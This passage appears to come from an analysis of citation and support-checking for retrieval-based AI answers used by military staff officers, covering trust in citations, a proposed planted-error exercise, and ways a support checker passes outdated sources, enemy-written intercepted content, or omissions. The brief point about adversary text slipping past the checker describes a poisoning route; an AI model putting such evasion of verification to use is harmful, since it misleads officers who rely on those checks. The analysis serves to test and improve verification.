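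They do cite a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues, in which highlighting the source text raised legal experts' trust in summaries and cut their editing time. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many errors the experts caught. They may have edited faster because the highlighting helped them check the summaries, or because they trusted the summaries more and checked them less.

No public experiment appears to have measured how often staff officers open the citations in an AI answer, or whether citations alone make them more confident. During an exercise, a force could plant known errors in a sample of answers, show half of the officers the answers with citations and half without, and record who opened the sources and who caught the errors.

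### Errors that pass the check

Bohannon writes that RAG-V's goal is "not to determine capital-T Truth" but to establish whether the cited sources support a claim. Even a perfect support checker would therefore pass the 90-day limit if the answer cited the 2019 edition of *Target Validation*, and it would pass anything the enemy had written into an intercepted message. A conformal guarantee based on support from these documents would count such claims as successes.

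Automatic correction can replace a correct answer with an outdated one. Suppose the search returns only the 2019 edition, but the model learned the current rule in training and writes "14 days". The checker would correctly find that the passage doesn't support the claim, and the rewriting step would change the answer to 90 days, the 2019 figure, with a citation that supports it.

A support check also doesn't look for what an answer leaves out. Farzi and colleagues' prototype lists the key facts in the testimony and marks the ones the summary omits, which is practical because each summary covers a single transcript. A military system could do the same with the few passages its search returned. If the March report was among them and the answer ignored it, the officer would see "Building 14 is a clinic" on the list of omissions. The list would not include that fact if the search had missed the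 report.
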